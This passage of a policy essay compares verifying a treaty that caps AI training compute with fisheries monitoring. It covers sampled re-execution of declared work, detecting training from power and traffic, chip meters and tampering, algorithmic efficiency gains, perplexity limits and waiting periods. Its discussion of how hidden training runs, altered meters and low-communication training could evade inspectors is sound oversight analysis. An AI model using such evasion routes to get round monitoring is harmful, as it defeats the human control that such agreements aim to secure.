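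At the same site, a lower limit is harder to verify than a higher one because it requires much better records. Reaching the draft's ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would take only about 0.7 million chip-hours, so the operator would have to account for almost 97 percent of the chip time. In fishing, by contrast, a lower quota doesn't change how an inspector weighs the fish.

Someone also has to check that the records are true. Scher and Thiergart propose repeating part of the declared work on other computers and comparing the results. Suppose the operator's records divide the 90 days into 1,000 equal blocks, and a hidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP fills 32 of them. If inspectors repeat 50 randomly chosen blocks, they have about an 81 percent chance of picking at least one of the 32. British Columbia's camera reviewers also check a sample, a tenth of each boat's hauls.

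This calculation assumes that repeating a false block always exposes it. It also assumes there is a data center that both governments trust not to leak their secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Fisheries monitoring avoids this problem because reviewers who watch video of a catch don't learn secrets worth billions to a rival country.

Inspectors could also recognize training from outside, by its power use and network traffic. Ansari reports that software identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who try to evade it. Even if operators were honest, the software would raise many false alarms. Suppose 20 of 1,000 jobs are training runs, and the software is right 95 percent of the time for both training runs and other jobs. It would correctly flag 19 training runs and wrongly flag 49 other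 jobs. Fewer than three in ten alarms would be right, so inspectors would need a second check, as they do for gaps in AIS.

Inspectors could also limit what the chips can do. Chips exchange far more data during training than during inference, so slow connections between groups of chips could prevent efficient training while letting a company serve its customers. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other but a slow link to the outside. MIRI's *Summary* of their paper, from March 2026, also suggests designing chips that can only do inference. Both ideas resemble fishing gear rules, which work if the banned gear is necessary for the catch. But training methods that need less communication are improving, and Ansari notes that startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections.

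### A meter on every chip

Unlike fishing gear, a chip could count its own operations. With a reliable meter, inspectors in the example of the 10,000 chips could add up the operations instead of estimating a rate. H100s already contain counters that track operations and memory use, but their makers designed them to find faults. Ansari considers these counters too easy to tamper with for a treaty between rivals.

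Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely enough as owners replaced older chips, for a total of 5.5 to 8 years. Retrofitting could be faster. Scher and Thiergart think one design, a secure processor attached to an existing chip, would take less than two years to develop and test.

A meter would not have to be tamper-proof. Ansari argues that even a government with excellent laboratories would find it impractical to alter thousands of chips one at a time, and inspectors could check a sample for signs of tampering. Those inspections would have to take place, though, and for many vessels the WCPFC has no recent record of anyone inspecting the tracking unit. Altering the design or the factory process is a more serious danger than altering individual chips, because every chip would then have the same flaw.

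### Better algorithms and effort creep

Even with accurate meters, effort creep would remain a problem, because a developer with better algorithms gets a more capable model from the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the FLOP needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year.

The earlier example of effort creep in fishing assumed a rise of only 3 percent a year. At the rate for AI, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need this much after four years:

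10²⁴ ÷ 3⁴ ≈ 1.2 × 10²² FLOP

A training run of that size is barely above the threshold at which the draft requires any approval. Sixteen H100s could complete it in about nine days, by the draft's estimate of their speed. To keep the permitted capability constant, negotiators would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year, and it would soon apply to computers that ordinary people own.

The draft deals with this in two ways. The head of its technical body could change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approved it. This is faster than waiting for an RFMO's annual meeting. The draft also bans research that would make training more efficient, and lets monitored runs use only approved techniques. The list of techniques works like a rule on fishing gear, but fisheries bodies don't try to stop people from developing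 better equipment, such as sonar. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think officials could verify the ban through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, since perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

Developers can also improve models without a large new training run. They can train a small model on a larger one's answers, adjust an existing model with little compute, or let a model compute for longer before it answers. A limit on the size of training runs covers little of this, much as a limit on the number of fishing vessels doesn't restrict how many hooks each vessel sets.

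### What should an agreement limit?

In November 2026, leaders of two of the largest AI companies proposed limits that don't depend mainly on FLOP. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued for using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower scores meaning better predictions. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal, under which developers would agree not to go past a certain score until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a defined milestone. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI also wanted labs to agree on limits, with safeguards before each further step.

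If a FLOP limit resembles a limit on fishing days, a perplexity limit is closer to a catch limit, because it applies to what training produces. A developer who found a more efficient way to learn from text would reach the limit sooner, so this form of creep would not weaken it. A commenter quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) prefers perplexity to computing power alone for much the same reason.

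But perplexity misses improvements that come after the first stage of training. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied models that anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, capability still rose about 52 percent as fast as it did among the best downloadable models overall, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75 percent. If the same is true of the leading companies' private models, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov says this is far from certain.

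Companies also need a common unit for measuring error. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total error of 1,000 units. One divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and scores 1.0 per token, while the other divides it into 1,250 and scores 0.8. A limit of 0.9 per token would stop only the second model. Measuring error per character would fix this, as fisheries officials do when they convert the weight of gutted fish to whole weight before comparing catches.

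A limit on perplexity might also push companies to put more effort into the later stages of training, which perplexity doesn't measure. OpenAI published its own perplexity figures with the proposal, even though they show competitors where it stands. An agreement could not rely on companies' own figures, so someone independent would have to test the models. Governments would also need to find undeclared models, so they would still need to track chips.

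In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive rejects a pause but wants legislation that includes risk assessments, outside testing and a "speed limit" on AI that helps to build better AI. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait.

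A waiting period resembles a closed fishing season. The checker needs to know the dates and whether anyone used the model for the forbidden purpose, but does not need to measure a quantity. The dates should be easy to establish if the company must declare each new model. Forbidden use is harder to check from outside because employees may use the same model for permitted work on the same day. Amodei therefore also wants evaluators inside the companies with access like an employee's, and Anthropic has begun working with some. Like fisheries observers, they would depend on the organization they watch, so it would matter who chose and paid them.

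### When one violation may be enough

Fisheries managers can live with some cheating. If a few vessels exceed their quotas, the stock may shrink, but managers can cut the next year's limit and the fish may recover. Scher and colleagues think that a single project to build superintelligence could be irreversible. Suppose inspectors would catch four out of five attempts, which would be an excellent result in most fisheries. Over five independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

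1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

Deterrence may also work less well for AI than for fishing. Patrols and lower prices together could make poaching toothfish unprofitable, but a government that expected superintelligence to give it lasting military dominance might accept almost any penalty.

How much this matters depends on where negotiators set the limit. Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ FLOP because they expect models of that size to be safe with the algorithms of 2025, so a run slightly over the limit would probably not be catastrophic in itself. That margin gives inspectors room for error, but better algorithms would eliminate it. People who doubt that superintelligence is close, or that it would be so dangerous, could reasonably accept a higher limit and weaker checks. Fisheries managers can test such judgements against the next stock assessment, but nobody has a comparable measure of how close a model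 is to being dangerous.

There is also less time to respond. At 40 percent of full speed, 10,000 chips would pass 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP after 58 days, so monthly inspections could still stop the run. They would pass 10²⁴ in just under three days, long before the next 90-day update of the chip register. Investigations that take years, as some do in the WCPFC, would be too late. An AI agreement with the draft's limit would need continuous monitoring and inspectors with the authority to stop a run at once.
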